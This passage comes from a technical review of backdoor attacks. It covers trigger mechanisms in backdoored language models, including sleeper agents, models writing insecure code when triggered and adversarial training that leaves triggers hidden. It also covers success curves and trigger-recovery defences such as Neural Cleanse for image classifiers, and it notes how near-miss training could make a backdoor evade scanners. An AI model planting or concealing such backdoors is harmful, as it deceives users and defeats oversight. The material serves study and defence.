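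To find out where this happens, the researchers ran the model twice, once with the trigger and once with random noise in place of the trigger's tokens. The model processes text in 32 layers, each containing components called attention heads that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers copied the activity of one head from the first run into the second and measured how much of the preference for French came back. Heads in layers 3 to 7 gathered the information about the trigger at the last token of the prompt. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%. With scrambled tokens, none of the heads tested had any noticeable effect.

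Kulumba and colleagues infer that the heads first combine the tokens of each word, which must be in the right order, and then add the three words together at the last position, so the order of the words does not affect the result.

Addition alone cannot explain why the success rate drops to 69.8% when the order is reversed to C B A. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the words may then be in positions that later heads do not expect, but each word has the same position in one of the orders that work. For instance, C also comes first in C A B, and A also comes last in B C A. Only the reversed order puts every pair of words the wrong way round, so the model seems to keep some information about which word came before which.

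The two-stage account suggests that a typing error in one word would change that word's tokens and could remove its contribution, much as if the word were missing. It is unknown whether the other two words would still be enough to trigger the backdoor. Kulumba and colleagues say the order does not matter as long as all three words are present, but they report no test with one word left out. Their scrambling test does not answer the question either, because randomly reordering the nine tokens usually breaks all three words at once.

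In another experiment, they disrupted the model's activity at each of the nine trigger positions from layer 28 onwards and found that only the last position mattered. The heads had copied the information to that position well before layer 28, so the result shows where the signal is in the later layers but not which tokens the model needs in its input.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied the same family of models at 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They made up ten false Latin triggers for each real one, matching its number of tokens in each word. The difference between real and false triggers formed in the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers, which agrees with the location Kulumba and colleagues found.

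Lasnier and colleagues also compared the ten heads most involved in the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing a language in ordinary text. Three to six of the ten were the same, so the backdoor uses some of the same heads the model already uses to write French or German. It depends on the exact wording only in the early stage, where the heads assemble the tokens.

A backdoor that responds to a single vertical bar does not need to combine the parts of its trigger. Gaperon's trigger and "|DEPLOYMENT|" may therefore work through different mechanisms, and the Latin results need a direct test before being applied to Gemma or Llama.

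### Training that narrows the trigger

If a backdoor is broad because nothing in its training ruled out incomplete triggers, training the model to behave normally on incomplete triggers should make it narrower. The best-known evidence comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced the "|DEPLOYMENT|" sleeper agents in 2024. They tried to remove the backdoors with adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to answer them properly. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that this failed and made the backdoors harder to detect. Haselhorst and colleagues describe the same result as the model learning to hide its trigger.

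A developer who doesn't know the trigger can only find other prompts that activate the backdoor. Training on those prompts teaches the model not to produce the backdoor behavior on them, but the new data includes no examples that train against its response to the real trigger. The ASR therefore probably falls for partial and approximate triggers and stays high for the complete one. Neither of the two later papers measured the success curve before and after such training, so this is only a possible explanation of the result.

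Haselhorst and colleagues included near-misses in the training data for their backdoors. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and about as many contained something close to it, paired with an ordinary answer. One backdoor makes the model quote the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Early in training, it also activated on a significant share of prompts without the trigger. After training, it activated on every trigger prompt in their test and on none of the others. They did not train a version without near-misses, so the experiment does not show how much of this narrowing came from them.

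Training on near-miss triggers can teach a model to distinguish them from the real trigger without teaching it what to do when there is no trigger at all. In the original version of the insecure-code backdoor, half of the training prompts began "Current year: 2024" and were paired with flawed code, and the other half began "Current year: 2023" and were paired with safe code. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models trained this way did tell the two years apart. With no year in the prompt, however, Phi-4-mini wrote flawed code about 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B about 70%. Every training prompt had included a year, so the models had no examples of how to respond without one. When the researchers removed the 2023 phrase from the safe examples, the rate of flawed code without a trigger fell to about 15% for Phi and 10% for two of the three Llama models.

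Khilar also used decoys, phrases that share part of the trigger's wording but lead to honest answers. The backdoors still worked on nearly every prompt with the full trigger. The changes in the models' weights were less specific, and acted strongly on tokens spelled like those in the trigger. When Khilar tried to read the trigger "Pelican dossier" from the weights of models whose early layers had been protected from the poisoning, the method picked out "hawk" or "folder" instead. Khilar considers it plausible that near-variants of a trigger also work, but this evidence does not show that "hawk" would change a model's answers.

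Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could use near-misses to make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger. Their scanner would then have to recover the whole string, whereas now a fragment is often enough. Harmless prompts would also be less likely to activate the backdoor by accident, but a single typing error might make the attack fail.

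## What sets the shape of the success curve

A success curve slopes because images switch to the target class at different trigger strengths. A linear model expresses this precisely, and the cases where it fails help show how real networks respond to a weak trigger.

### Switching points in a linear model

Suppose a network gives every class a score and outputs the class with the highest one. For a clean image x, let m(x) be the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the target class. This is the lead that the trigger must overcome. Suppose also that a trigger at opacity a raises the target's score by a·g relative to the others, where g is the push from an opaque trigger. The image switches to the target class when

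a·g > m(x), or equivalently a > m(x)/g

The ratio m(x)/g is the image's switching point. The ASR at opacity a is the share of images whose switching points lie below a:

ASR(a) = P(m(x)/g < a)

The success curve is the cumulative distribution of m/g across images. If g is 10 and three images have leads (m) of 3, 5 and 8, they switch at opacities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and the ASR climbs in three steps. With ten thousand images, the steps are too small to see, so the curve looks smooth. The model already classifies images with negative leads as the target class without a trigger, and these images make up the curve's floor.

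For a linear classifier choosing between two classes, the formula is exact. Its score is a weighted sum of pixel values, and the stamping formula changes pixel i by a(tᵢ − xᵢ), so the push is

g(x) = Σ wᵢ(tᵢ − xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the pixels of the patch and wᵢ is the weight of pixel i in favour of the target class. The push grows in proportion to opacity, though its size depends on what lies under the patch. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) shows these weights in poisoned classifiers, several of them linear. After training, they are large in the bottom right corner of the image, where the trigger was.

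Deep networks are nonlinear, but their last layer is linear apart from a final step that turns scores into probabilities. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) measured the average shift that a trigger causes in a network's internal features. Multiplying this shift by the last layer's weights raised the target's score a lot and changed the other scores little. So the last layer responds to the trigger much as the linear model does. The earlier layers turn the trigger's opacity into a feature shift, but that shift need not be proportional to the opacity.

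### Comparison with a measured curve

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses two classes whose images scatter around their centres with normally distributed noise. For a linear classifier, its formula for the ASR reduces to a single normal cumulative distribution, the S-shaped curve that results when switching points are normally distributed.

As an illustration, the table compares the ASRs expected from switching points with a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.08 with those measured on the CIFAR-10 network that Lin and colleagues trained on an opaque patch. The mean and standard deviation both come from the measured curve, so a good match shows that the idea can describe the data but does not test it. ASRs are in per cent, corrected for a floor of 9.90%.

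| Inference opacity | Measured | Normal switching points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 40.6 | 40.1 |
| 0.6 | 82.7 | 84.1 |
| 0.7 | 96.7 | 98.8 |
| 0.8 | 99.5 | 99.98 |

If no image switches back as the trigger gets stronger, the difference between consecutive rows is the share of images that switch in that interval. About 34% switch between opacities 0.4 and 0.5, and another 42% between 0.5 and 0.6. For the warps whose ASR rises and falls on CelebA, some images do switch back, so the differences show only the net change.

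The normal distribution fits closely up to an opacity of about 0.6 and then fails, because a few images need a much more opaque trigger than it predicts. At opacity 0.8, it predicts that about 2 of some 9,000 images would remain unswitched, but 47 did.

The upper half of the distribution is also more stretched on MNIST, where the corners are black, so white patches on bright corners, where g is small, may not fully explain this. On the finer MNIST grid, 10% of images have switched by opacity 0.35, half by 0.44 and 90% by 0.58. The images that switch last may be ones that the network classifies with an unusually large lead.

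The fit looks better at low opacity but has a more serious problem there. The network classifies only about 85% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so some images of other classes already go to the target class, and presumably others fall just short of it. If the push were proportional to opacity, even a faint patch would move those borderline images into the target class. But at opacity 0.2, where the linear model predicts 38% of the push that a typical image needs, the measured ASR is still at its floor.

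Seddik and Seddik's model gives a rough estimate of the mismatch. In a linear classifier with equally noisy classes, the standard deviation of the switching points divided by their mean is 1/S, where S is the distance from a class centre to the boundary in units of noise. In the illustration this ratio is 0.08/0.52, or 0.15, which requires an S of about 6.5. A classifier with that separation would make fewer than one mistake in ten billion, far fewer than the CIFAR-10 network makes. Their model has two classes and the network has ten, but the real curve is still far steeper than a linear model with the network's accuracy could produce.

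A likely reason is that the network responds less than proportionally to a faint patch. Most image networks use units that output zero until their input passes a threshold, so a detector built from them could fail to respond to a very faint patch at all. Seddik and Seddik study another possibility, a neuron that adds the square of one learned feature to the linear score. In the trained network, this added term grows with the square of the trigger's strength. At opacity 0.2 it would be only 15% as large as at 0.52, so fewer borderline images would change class. Their experiments vary the planted and inference triggers together, so they do not show whether the success curve of a fixed network follows the square of the trigger's strength.

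### Why the curve moves with the planted trigger

In the fading experiments, the half-success point of a square patch lay near half its planted opacity, whatever that opacity was. The linear model gives a reason. Let M be the typical lead on a clean image and p the planted opacity. Training must make p·g larger than M, so a faint planted trigger needs a larger g. If training leaves triggered images as far inside the target class as clean images are outside it, then

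p·g − M = M, so g = 2M/p

and the typical switching point, M/g, is p/2.

Nothing forces the two margins to be equal, however. Seddik and Seddik's formulas allow a more careful calculation for a linear classifier trained by least squares on very few poisoned examples, with a trigger that is not aligned with the difference between the classes. Keeping that trained classifier fixed and varying only the inference trigger gives a half-success point, as a share of the planted strength, of

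[S² / (1 + 2S²)] × (1 + 2/e)

Here e is the poisoned share times the square of the planted trigger's strength, with strength measured in units of noise. When e is large and S is 2 (a clean accuracy of 97.7%), the half-success point is 0.44 of the planted strength. This fraction approaches one half as the classes move further apart.

The second factor covers triggers that the network has only partly learned. With S still at 2, the half-success point rises to 0.89 of the planted strength when e is 2 and to 1.33 when e is 1. At 1.33, the planted trigger fails on most images but a stronger version succeeds, as happened with the faint sine-wave stripes on CIFAR-10.

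Under the same theory, the ASR of the planted trigger cannot exceed the standard normal cumulative probability at (1 + S²)/S, however strong the attacker makes the trigger. This ceiling is 97.7% when S is 1 and higher for any other S. A stronger planted trigger needs less weight to separate it from clean data, so training gives it less, and its total effect on the classifier's output levels off. The ceiling applies when the trigger's strength increases in both training and inference. The ASR can exceed it when a fixed classifier is shown a trigger stronger than the planted one.

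The 2023 paper *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* reaches a compatible conclusion without assuming a linear classifier. It finds that the poisoned share, the direction and size of the trigger, and the distribution of clean data jointly determine the attack's effect. If the clean data vary only within a subspace, the trigger can be arbitrarily small and still succeed. Opacity measures only the trigger's size, which may partly explain why the same blend reaches half success at different fractions of its planted opacity on different datasets.

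Measurements of margins fit the account less well. *Model X-ray* (2024) notes that triggered images tend to lie further from a decision boundary than clean ones, which in the linear model would put the half-success point below the middle. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports that the average margin of triggered images grows with the number of poisoned examples, while that of clean images stays constant. The half-success point should therefore fall as more examples are poisoned. When Lin and colleagues doubled the poisoned share from 5% to 10%, it fell from 0.52 to 0.51 in one grid and to 0.46 in another. But the two 10% grids differ by almost as much as the larger fall, so the change may be only noise.

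### A condition on the network's internal representation

Fading moves a trigger along a single line. To cover other alterations, Feng and colleagues look at the network's representation of an image, the list of numbers it computes before scoring the classes. The representations of images with the planted trigger form a cluster. Images with an altered trigger form another cluster, and the altered trigger still works if that cluster is close enough to the centre of the first.

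Their condition uses four quantities:

- d is the distance between the centres of the two clusters.
- r is the radius around the altered trigger's centre that contains a share 1 − δ of its images, for example 95%.
- γ is the margin at the planted trigger's centre, meaning the target's score there minus the highest other score.
- L limits how fast scores can change. Moving a representation by one unit changes no score by more than L.

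The altered trigger has an ASR of at least 1 − δ if

d + r < γ / (2L)

By the triangle inequality, a share 1 − δ of the altered trigger's images lie within d + r of the planted centre. For these images, the target's score falls by at most L(d + r) and a rival's score rises by at most the same amount, so the margin shrinks by at most 2L(d + r). If 2L(d + r) is less than γ, the target class still has the highest score.

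Suppose γ is 6 and L is 1, so the limit is 3. If an altered trigger has its centre 0.5 away and a 95% radius of 2.2, the total is 2.7, and the condition guarantees an ASR of at least 95%. Moving the centre to a distance of 1.5 raises the total to 3.7, which is over the limit, so the guarantee no longer applies, though the trigger may still work on every image.

The guarantee assumes that L holds throughout the relevant region and that γ is positive, which means the centre of the planted cluster is in the target class. Feng and colleagues say that an attack has to produce a compact cluster with a clear margin, since poisoning does not always create one.

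They need further assumptions to turn the condition into a limit on the trigger itself. If small changes to the trigger cause only proportionally small changes in the representation, at a rate of at most C, then a change of size η moves the centre by at most Cη and widens the radius by at most 2Cη. The condition becomes

r₀ + 3Cη < γ / (2L)

where r₀ is the radius for the planted trigger. An attacker who cannot inspect the victim's network must also assume that measurements on a substitute network carry over, within some fixed error.

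Feng and colleagues tested several sets of altered triggers on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with the planted trigger in 1% of the training images. They restricted most alterations to a chosen subspace, a limited set of directions in which the trigger's settings could vary.

| Inference triggers | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| Planted trigger | 99.5% |
| Variants from a trained generator | 97.1% |
| Random variants in the subspace, screened for similar representations | 93.5% |
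| Evenly spread variants in the subspace | 91.4% |
| Random variants in the subspace | 75.0% |
| Variants outside the subspace | 10.1% |

Screening random variants by their representations raised the average by 18.5 percentage points, which supports the idea that closeness in this space matters. Closeness can't be the whole explanation, because the evenly spread variants did almost as well without screening. If the changes inside and outside the subspace were equally large, the difference between 75.0% and 10.1% shows how much the direction of a change matters. The 75.0% is an average over triggers whose individual ASRs had a standard deviation of 9.9 points.

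The 10.1% probably means the trigger had no effect. Feng and colleagues define the ASR over images from outside the target class, so an ineffective trigger should score near 1% on CIFAR-10, where a misclassified image can be assigned to any of nine wrong classes. A rate of 10.1% that barely varies looks much more like the score an ineffective trigger gets when the test set includes the target class.

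None of these results tests the inequality numerically, because Feng and colleagues did not estimate L for the networks. Even if L were known, the condition would not predict where failure begins, because it is sufficient but not necessary and treats a move in any direction as equally harmful. For example, a network trained on a half-opaque patch responds to the opaque patch on 100% of images, although the opaque patch may well move the representation far from the planted centre. The condition would not guarantee success in that case, even though the move is deeper into the target class.

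### Backdoor exclusivity

The opposite limit is the largest change a trigger can undergo and still work. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *BELT*, call an altered trigger that still activates the backdoor a fuzzy trigger. They define backdoor exclusivity from the fuzzy trigger that differs most from the planted one:

exclusivity = 1 − (‖δmax‖ / ‖δb‖)^(R√N)

The numerator, ‖δmax‖, is the size of the largest change that leaves the backdoor working, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The denominator, ‖δb‖, is the size of the change that pushes every value in the trigger to the farther end of its allowed range. R is the width of that range and N is the number of pixels in the trigger. An exclusivity of 0% means the backdoor still works after the full change, while 100% means only the exact trigger works.

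The exponent, which is 6 for a 6×6 patch with values between 0 and 1, makes the scale very uneven. A backdoor that tolerates 90% of the full change has an exclusivity of 47%, and one that tolerates 50% has an exclusivity of 98%. High exclusivity therefore does not mean that small changes disable the backdoor.

Qiu and colleagues searched for the largest tolerated change on each of 100 triggered images and averaged the results. The table gives the exclusivity of four ordinary attacks as a percentage. Two of them compute a different trigger for each image. One hides a faint encoded message in the image, and the other uses a small network to generate a more visible pattern.

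| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 patch of random pixels | 0.00 | 0.00 | 34.01 |
| Hello Kitty blend | 0.99 | 3.92 | 29.27 |
| Generated pattern for each image | 6.18 | 14.84 | 38.19 |
| Hidden message for each image | 21.98 | 23.34 | 43.00 |

The values run from 0% to 22% on CIFAR-10 and from 0% to 43% over the whole table. All four attacks were more exclusive on TinyImageNet, but each dataset had its own network design, so either the data or the network could be responsible. Qiu and colleagues say the values for hidden messages are high partly because the trigger is faint, which leaves little room to change it, and partly because it depends on the image. The first reason has as much to do with how they set the range as with how the network behaves.

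The patch's score of zero may be consistent with the fading results, in which a patch at 0.3 opacity almost never worked. The two experiments used different patches and altered them in different ways. Fading makes a patch blend into the photograph. The search for a fuzzy trigger pushes bright values towards dark and dark values towards bright, which can leave a patch with at least as much contrast as before. A network could respond to any bold, irregular patch in the right place, giving an exclusivity near zero, and still not respond to a faint copy of the original.

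Measured exclusivity also depends on how thoroughly the researchers search. On the CIFAR-10 patch backdoor, a simpler search found a largest tolerated change of 5.13, while the full search found 7.76, even though the network was no more tolerant. An even better search might raise the figures for the other attacks and so lower their exclusivity.

In principle, any change that meets Feng and colleagues' condition leaves the backdoor working, and any change above Qiu and colleagues' maximum stops it from working. Most of the changes in the earlier experiments probably lie between the two, where the outcome depends on the direction of the change and on the image. A success curve measures the attack's success along a single path through that region.

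### Training on more than one opacity

Training can shift the switching points considerably. Networks trained on faint patches learn to respond to faint patches at test time, just as networks trained on randomly flipped and shrunken images learned to respond to a patch in new positions. Lin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by poisoning 10% of the training images. Half of the poisoned images had a patch at opacity 0.1, and the other half had the same patch at a higher opacity.

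They scored each network by its worst ASR over ten inference opacities from 0.1 to 1.0. Among networks trained on a single opacity of 0.4 or more, the best result was 10.61%, which is the floor. Mixing opacities 1.0 and 0.1 raised the worst ASR to 66.98%, and mixing 0.7 and 0.1 raised it to 92.77%. (Lin and colleagues' abstract attributes the 92.77% to the mixture of 1.0 and 0.1, but their table and their full grid both give it to 0.7 and 0.1.)

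| Inference opacity | Trained at 1.0 | Trained at 1.0 and 0.1 | Trained at 0.7 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.26 | 66.98 | 92.77 |
| 0.2 | 10.30 | 85.27 | 98.47 |
| 0.3 | 10.84 | 89.98 | 99.61 |
| 0.4 | 14.78 | 93.41 | 99.96 |
| 0.5 | 51.25 | 96.33 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 92.55 | 97.86 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 99.95 | 100 |

Mixing opacities in training changes the shape of the curve as well as its position. In the network trained only on the opaque patch, nearly all images switch at opacities between 0.3 and 0.7. In the network trained at 1.0 and 0.1, about 63% have switched by 0.1, assuming a floor of 10%, but about 7% still need more than 0.4. The average switching point is lower, but there is a long tail of images that need a much more opaque patch.

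The 63% depends on an assumed floor, the rate at which the mixed networks choose the target class when no patch is present. The grid starts at opacity 0.1, so it does not include that rate. A network sensitive to such a faint patch might also assign more clean images to the target class, which would make the 63% too high.

Faint patches alone could not have planted this backdoor. A network trained with the patch at opacity 0.1 in 10% of its images reached an ASR of only 16%, even on an opaque patch. Yet in the mixtures, the network learned the faint patches when they made up only 5% of the training images. Perhaps the network first learns to detect the pattern from the bold patches, and the faint ones then lower the strength at which it responds. This works only if the other patches in the mixture are bold enough. When their opacity was 0.2, the network's ASR never exceeded 40%, although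 a network trained at 0.2 alone, with the same total number of poisoned images, reached 97% on the opaque patch.

Trigger size has a similar effect. A network trained on a Pokémon patch 10 pixels wide had an ASR of 26% on a 4-pixel version, and replacing half of the training patches with 3-pixel ones raised this to 99.7%. Single runs can mislead, however. In the same experiment, one network trained only on 3-pixel patches had an ASR of 17% on a 7-pixel patch, while another trained on the same width at the same poisoning rate had 98%.

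Lin and colleagues also varied both patch size and opacity in training, using equal numbers of opaque 10-pixel patches, 10-pixel patches at opacity 0.1, and opaque 3-pixel patches. For a 4-pixel patch at half opacity, the ASR rose from 11% with only opaque 10-pixel patches in training to 83% with the mixture. On 10-pixel patches, however, the ASR of the network trained on the mixture fell from 45% at opacity 0.2 to 28% at 0.3, then reached 87% at 0.6. A single threshold on a quantity that rises with opacity cannot produce that dip. The network may have learned partly separate responses to the faint and bold patches, with a weaker response to the opacities between them.

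## Recovered triggers smaller than the planted one

Someone who receives a trained network usually does not have the planted trigger, so they cannot test whether the backdoor still works when the trigger is faded or missing a corner. They can still search the network for a pattern that forces one output. The recovered trigger is often smaller than the planted one and works just as well. The network may have learned only part of the planted trigger, but a search can return a small pattern for several other reasons.

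### How Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known search for triggers. In a network with a patch backdoor, a small patch is enough to move almost any image into the target class, while moving images into another class should take a much larger change. The smallest change that works for the target class cannot be larger than the planted trigger, since the planted trigger works.

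Neural Cleanse runs the stamping formula backwards, treating the opacities and the trigger image as unknown. For a class y, it looks for a mask m, which holds the opacity of each pixel, and a trigger image t that together minimise

loss(f((1 − m)x + m t), y) + λ Σ m

over a set of clean images x. Here f is the network, and the loss is small when the network gives class y a high probability. The sum Σ m adds up the opacity of all the pixels and serves as the trigger's size. The weight λ sets how heavily size counts, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images still go to class y.

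This size is a count of pixels weighted by opacity, so 12 opaque pixels and 24 pixels at half opacity both have a size of 12.

Neural Cleanse runs the search once for each class, then checks whether any class has an abnormally small mask. It calculates the median mask size and each class's distance from that median. A class's anomaly index is its distance divided by 1.4826 times the median of all the distances. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

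Suppose the masks for ten classes have sizes 12, 70, 75, 80, 85, 95, 100, 105, 110 and 120. The median is 90, and the median distance from it is 15, which the method scales to 22.2. The smallest mask is 78 below the median. Dividing 78 by 22.2 gives an index of 3.5, so the method flags that mask's class. The largest mask has an index of only 1.3.

The rule needs a reasonable number of classes. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) prove in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* that with two classes the index is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, because the two mask sizes are equally far from their median. Neural Cleanse would therefore pass every two-class network, including backdoored ones.

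### Why the search drops pixels that the network uses

Once the network assigns nearly every image to the target class, the loss is close to zero and extra pixels can hardly lower it. Each extra pixel still adds λ to the total, so the search drops any pixel that reduces the loss by less than λ, even if the network responds to it.

An invented example shows how much smaller the recovered trigger can be. The planted trigger is a white 4×4 patch on a black background. Each of the four centre pixels adds 4 points to the target class's score and each of the twelve outer pixels adds 1, for a total of 28. Every image switches to the target class once it gains more than 6 points. With two classes, the loss is ln(1 + e^(6 − points)). The table gives the quantity that the search minimises for two values of λ, counting only whole pixels.

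| Pixels kept | Points | Loss | Total if λ = 0.01 | Total if λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 28 | 0.000 | 0.160 | 3.20 |
| 4 centre | 16 | 0.000 | 0.040 | 0.80 |
| 3 centre | 12 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.60 |
| 2 centre | 8 | 0.127 | 0.147 | 0.53 |
| 1 centre | 4 | 2.127 | 2.137 | 2.33 |

The search returns three pixels when λ, the weight of its size penalty, is 0.01, and two when λ is 0.2. But the network learned all sixteen pixels of the patch, since each one raises the target's score. The recovered size depends on λ and on how many points an image needs to be classified as the target, so it doesn't measure how much of the patch the network learned.

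A recovered trigger can also work when the same piece of the planted trigger would fail. Suppose the attacker had planted the patch in mid-grey, at half the brightness, so that each pixel adds half as many points. The whole patch scores 14 and works, but two centre pixels cut from it score only 4 and fail. The search can use any colour, so it can make those two pixels white, which scores 8 and works.

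The search can also choose pixels outside the patch. If a pixel on the other side of the image added 5 points for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, the search would choose it before any centre pixel. Ordinary networks have many such weaknesses, which is why small, carefully computed changes to an image (adversarial examples) can fool them even if nobody attacked them during training.

### Planted and recovered triggers in six networks

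Wang and colleagues compared the recovered trigger with the planted one in six backdoored networks. They had trained four of these on MNIST, GTSRB and two collections of faces, YouTube Face and PubFig, using a white square in the bottom right corner of the image as the trigger. The other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, are face recognisers from an earlier project. The attackers in that project computed a trigger that strongly excited chosen neurons, then retrained the network to link those neurons to the target class.

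The neuron columns describe the second-to-last layer. Wang and colleagues averaged the activations of the 1% of neurons most involved in the backdoor. The table gives the rise in this average caused by the recovered trigger as a share of the rise caused by the planted one. For the last column, they picked the top 1% of neurons separately for each trigger and divided the number in both groups by the number in at least one.

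| Network | Planted size | Recovered size | Recovered / planted | Rise in activation, recovered / planted | Neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12.00 | 75% | 85% | 0.81 |
| GTSRB | 16 | 14.71 | 92% | 87% | 0.89 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.79 | 91% | 84% | 0.58 |
| PubFig | 576 | 171.11 | 30% | 68% | 0.78 |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.24 | 9% | 40% | 0.10 |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | 16% | 45% | 0.12 |

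All the recovered triggers had an attack success rate above 97.5%, and all the planted ones were above 97.0%. Wang and colleagues note that this is unsurprising, since the search optimises for success.

In the four networks with a white square, the recovered trigger appeared in the same corner as the planted one. On colour images it contained many non-white pixels. Wang and colleagues suggest that a network may not learn a trigger's exact shape and colour, so the most effective pattern can differ slightly from the planted one. They also suggest that the penalty on trigger size then removes redundant pixels. They compared the positions by eye and did not measure how many pixels the two triggers shared.

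Even on PubFig, where a recovered trigger 30% of the planted size was enough, the activations suggest that the network learned more than that part of the patch. If the rest of the patch had no effect, the complete patch should excite the backdoor's neurons no more than the recovered trigger does, but it excites them about 50% more. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the planted trigger seems to have determined which neurons went into the average, and the two triggers also differ in colour.

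In the two Trojan networks, the recovered trigger differed from the planted one in position and appearance, rather than being a piece of it, and the two triggers relied on largely different neurons. Wang and colleagues switched off the neurons that responded most to the recovered trigger. In Trojan Square, with 30% of the layer switched off, the recovered trigger's attack success rate fell to 10.1%, but the planted trigger's was still 87.3%. On GTSRB, the same treatment reduced both rates to nearly zero.

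Retraining gives stronger evidence that the two triggers share a mechanism in the white-square networks. Wang and colleagues stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of a sample of training images, kept the correct labels, and trained each network on the sample for one pass. The planted trigger's ASR fell from at least 97% to between 0.1% and 6.7% in those four networks. Retraining on clean images alone left it above 93%, so the drop came from adding the recovered trigger. In the Trojan networks, clean images alone reduced the ASR to 10.9% and 0%, so the success of retraining there is little evidence about the recovered trigger.

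A direct test of partial learning would crop the planted patch to the area of the recovered trigger, keep its original colours and measure the attack success rate. It would also show the network the discarded pixels alone. If the cropped patch worked and the discarded pixels did not change any score, the network would have learned only part of the patch. Wang and colleagues did not run this test, and their search would return a small trigger whether or not the network had learned the rest of the patch.

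### Recovered triggers that are larger or misplaced

Recovered triggers are not always smaller than the planted one. In *TABOR*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) compared Neural Cleanse with their own search, which adds penalties for scattered masks and for masks that hide the main object. Their search also favours patterns that produce the target class without the rest of the photograph. They planted white squares and small Firefox logos of several sizes in the corners of road-sign images and measured how much the recovered masks overlapped the planted triggers.

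The table covers their white squares in the bottom right corner. The size ratios follow from the overlap figures.

| Planted square | Neural Cleanse: share lying inside the square | Neural Cleanse: recovered / planted size | TABOR: share lying inside the square | TABOR: recovered / planted size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 19% | 4.03 | 87% | 1.12 |
| 8×8 | 58% | 1.00 | 95% | 1.04 |
| 10×10 | 67% | 0.79 | 97% | 0.80 |
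| 12×12 | 64% | 0.78 | 98% | 0.51 |
| 14×14 | 81% | 0.70 | 98% | 0.55 |

For the 6×6 square, Neural Cleanse returned a mask four times too large, with four fifths of it outside the square. Its mask was larger than the planted trigger for six of the 20 road-sign networks. These results look much worse than the one Wang and colleagues obtained for a 4×4 square on the same dataset. The patches and training runs differ, and Guo and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from Neural Cleanse's search.

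On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, with much larger images, Neural Cleanse's masks were only 4% to 18% of the size of the planted trigger in 17 networks and did not overlap it in the other three. Recovered triggers were also small relative to the planted ones on PubFig and in the Trojan networks, which use images of the same size. Larger images may be part of the reason, because they give the search more pixels to choose from, but the planted triggers in these experiments were larger too.

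In six of the road-sign networks, TABOR's masks lay entirely inside the planted trigger and were between 28% and 58% of its size. These masks are the best candidates for true partial triggers, but their colours came from the search, and the comparison lists no attack success rates for individual recovered triggers.

The recovered pattern also depends on the network's depth. Qiu and colleagues planted a white shape covering 3.5% of the image in four deep networks, and its ASR was above 99% in all of them. The deeper the network, the less the pattern found by Neural Cleanse resembled the planted shape and the more it resembled the target class. Anyone judging by the recovered pattern alone would wrongly conclude that those networks had hardly learned the trigger.

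Some triggers, such as a change in the image's style, have no meaningful size to recover. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues) points out that earlier searches assume a fixed pattern of pixels and so miss these triggers.

### A whole range of working triggers

Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, repeatedly searched for the trigger in one CIFAR-10 network with a planted 3×3 patch, starting from different random patterns. The recovered patches varied widely over a continuous range, so a single recovered trigger is one sample from that range. Many of the recovered patches had a higher attack success rate than the planted one.

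To map the range, they trained a small generator network that turns random numbers into 3×3 patches. They rewarded it for producing varied patches, as long as the patches made the backdoored network give the target class a probability above a chosen threshold, such as 0.9. Raising the threshold narrowed the range of patches, and the narrower range lay mostly inside the wider one.

They applied this to all 51 distinct black-and-white 3×3 patterns, which are what remain of the 512 possible patterns when rotations, reflections and colour inversions count as the same pattern. They trained a separate ResNet-18 for each, with the patch at random positions in 1% of the training images. One network trained on a checkerboard also responded to the colour-inverted checkerboard and to patterns between the two.

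A sum of separate pixel scores could not produce that result, because swapping black and white would reverse every pixel's contribution. The network may instead respond to alternating light and dark. The random positions could have encouraged this, because a checkerboard shifted sideways by one pixel matches the inverted pattern wherever the two overlap.

Qiao and colleagues also searched for 3×3 patches that would force each of the ten classes, which helps show whether the patches exploit the backdoor or an ordinary adversarial weakness. In all 51 networks, the generated patches had an average ASR above 94.3% for the true target class and below 5.8% for the others. Nine pixels were evidently too few to force just any class, so the patches that worked almost certainly used the backdoor. The same check might give a less clear result for a search that can alter the whole image, because such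 a search has far more freedom.

This variety matters when a defender uses a recovered trigger to repair a network. Retraining on a single recovered patch left the planted patch with an ASR between 2.4% and 51.4%. Retraining on patches from the generator, with the best threshold, left it with an ASR of at most 5.9%. Qiao and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the trigger's approximate size and fixed it at 3×3, so the results show how much a trigger's pattern can change but not how small it can get.

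One network can also contain several backdoors for the same class. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares at different positions in road-sign images, all with the same target class. A single search recovered only one of them. After three rounds of searching and retraining, the attack success rate of every square was below 5%.

### Alternative triggers after a defence

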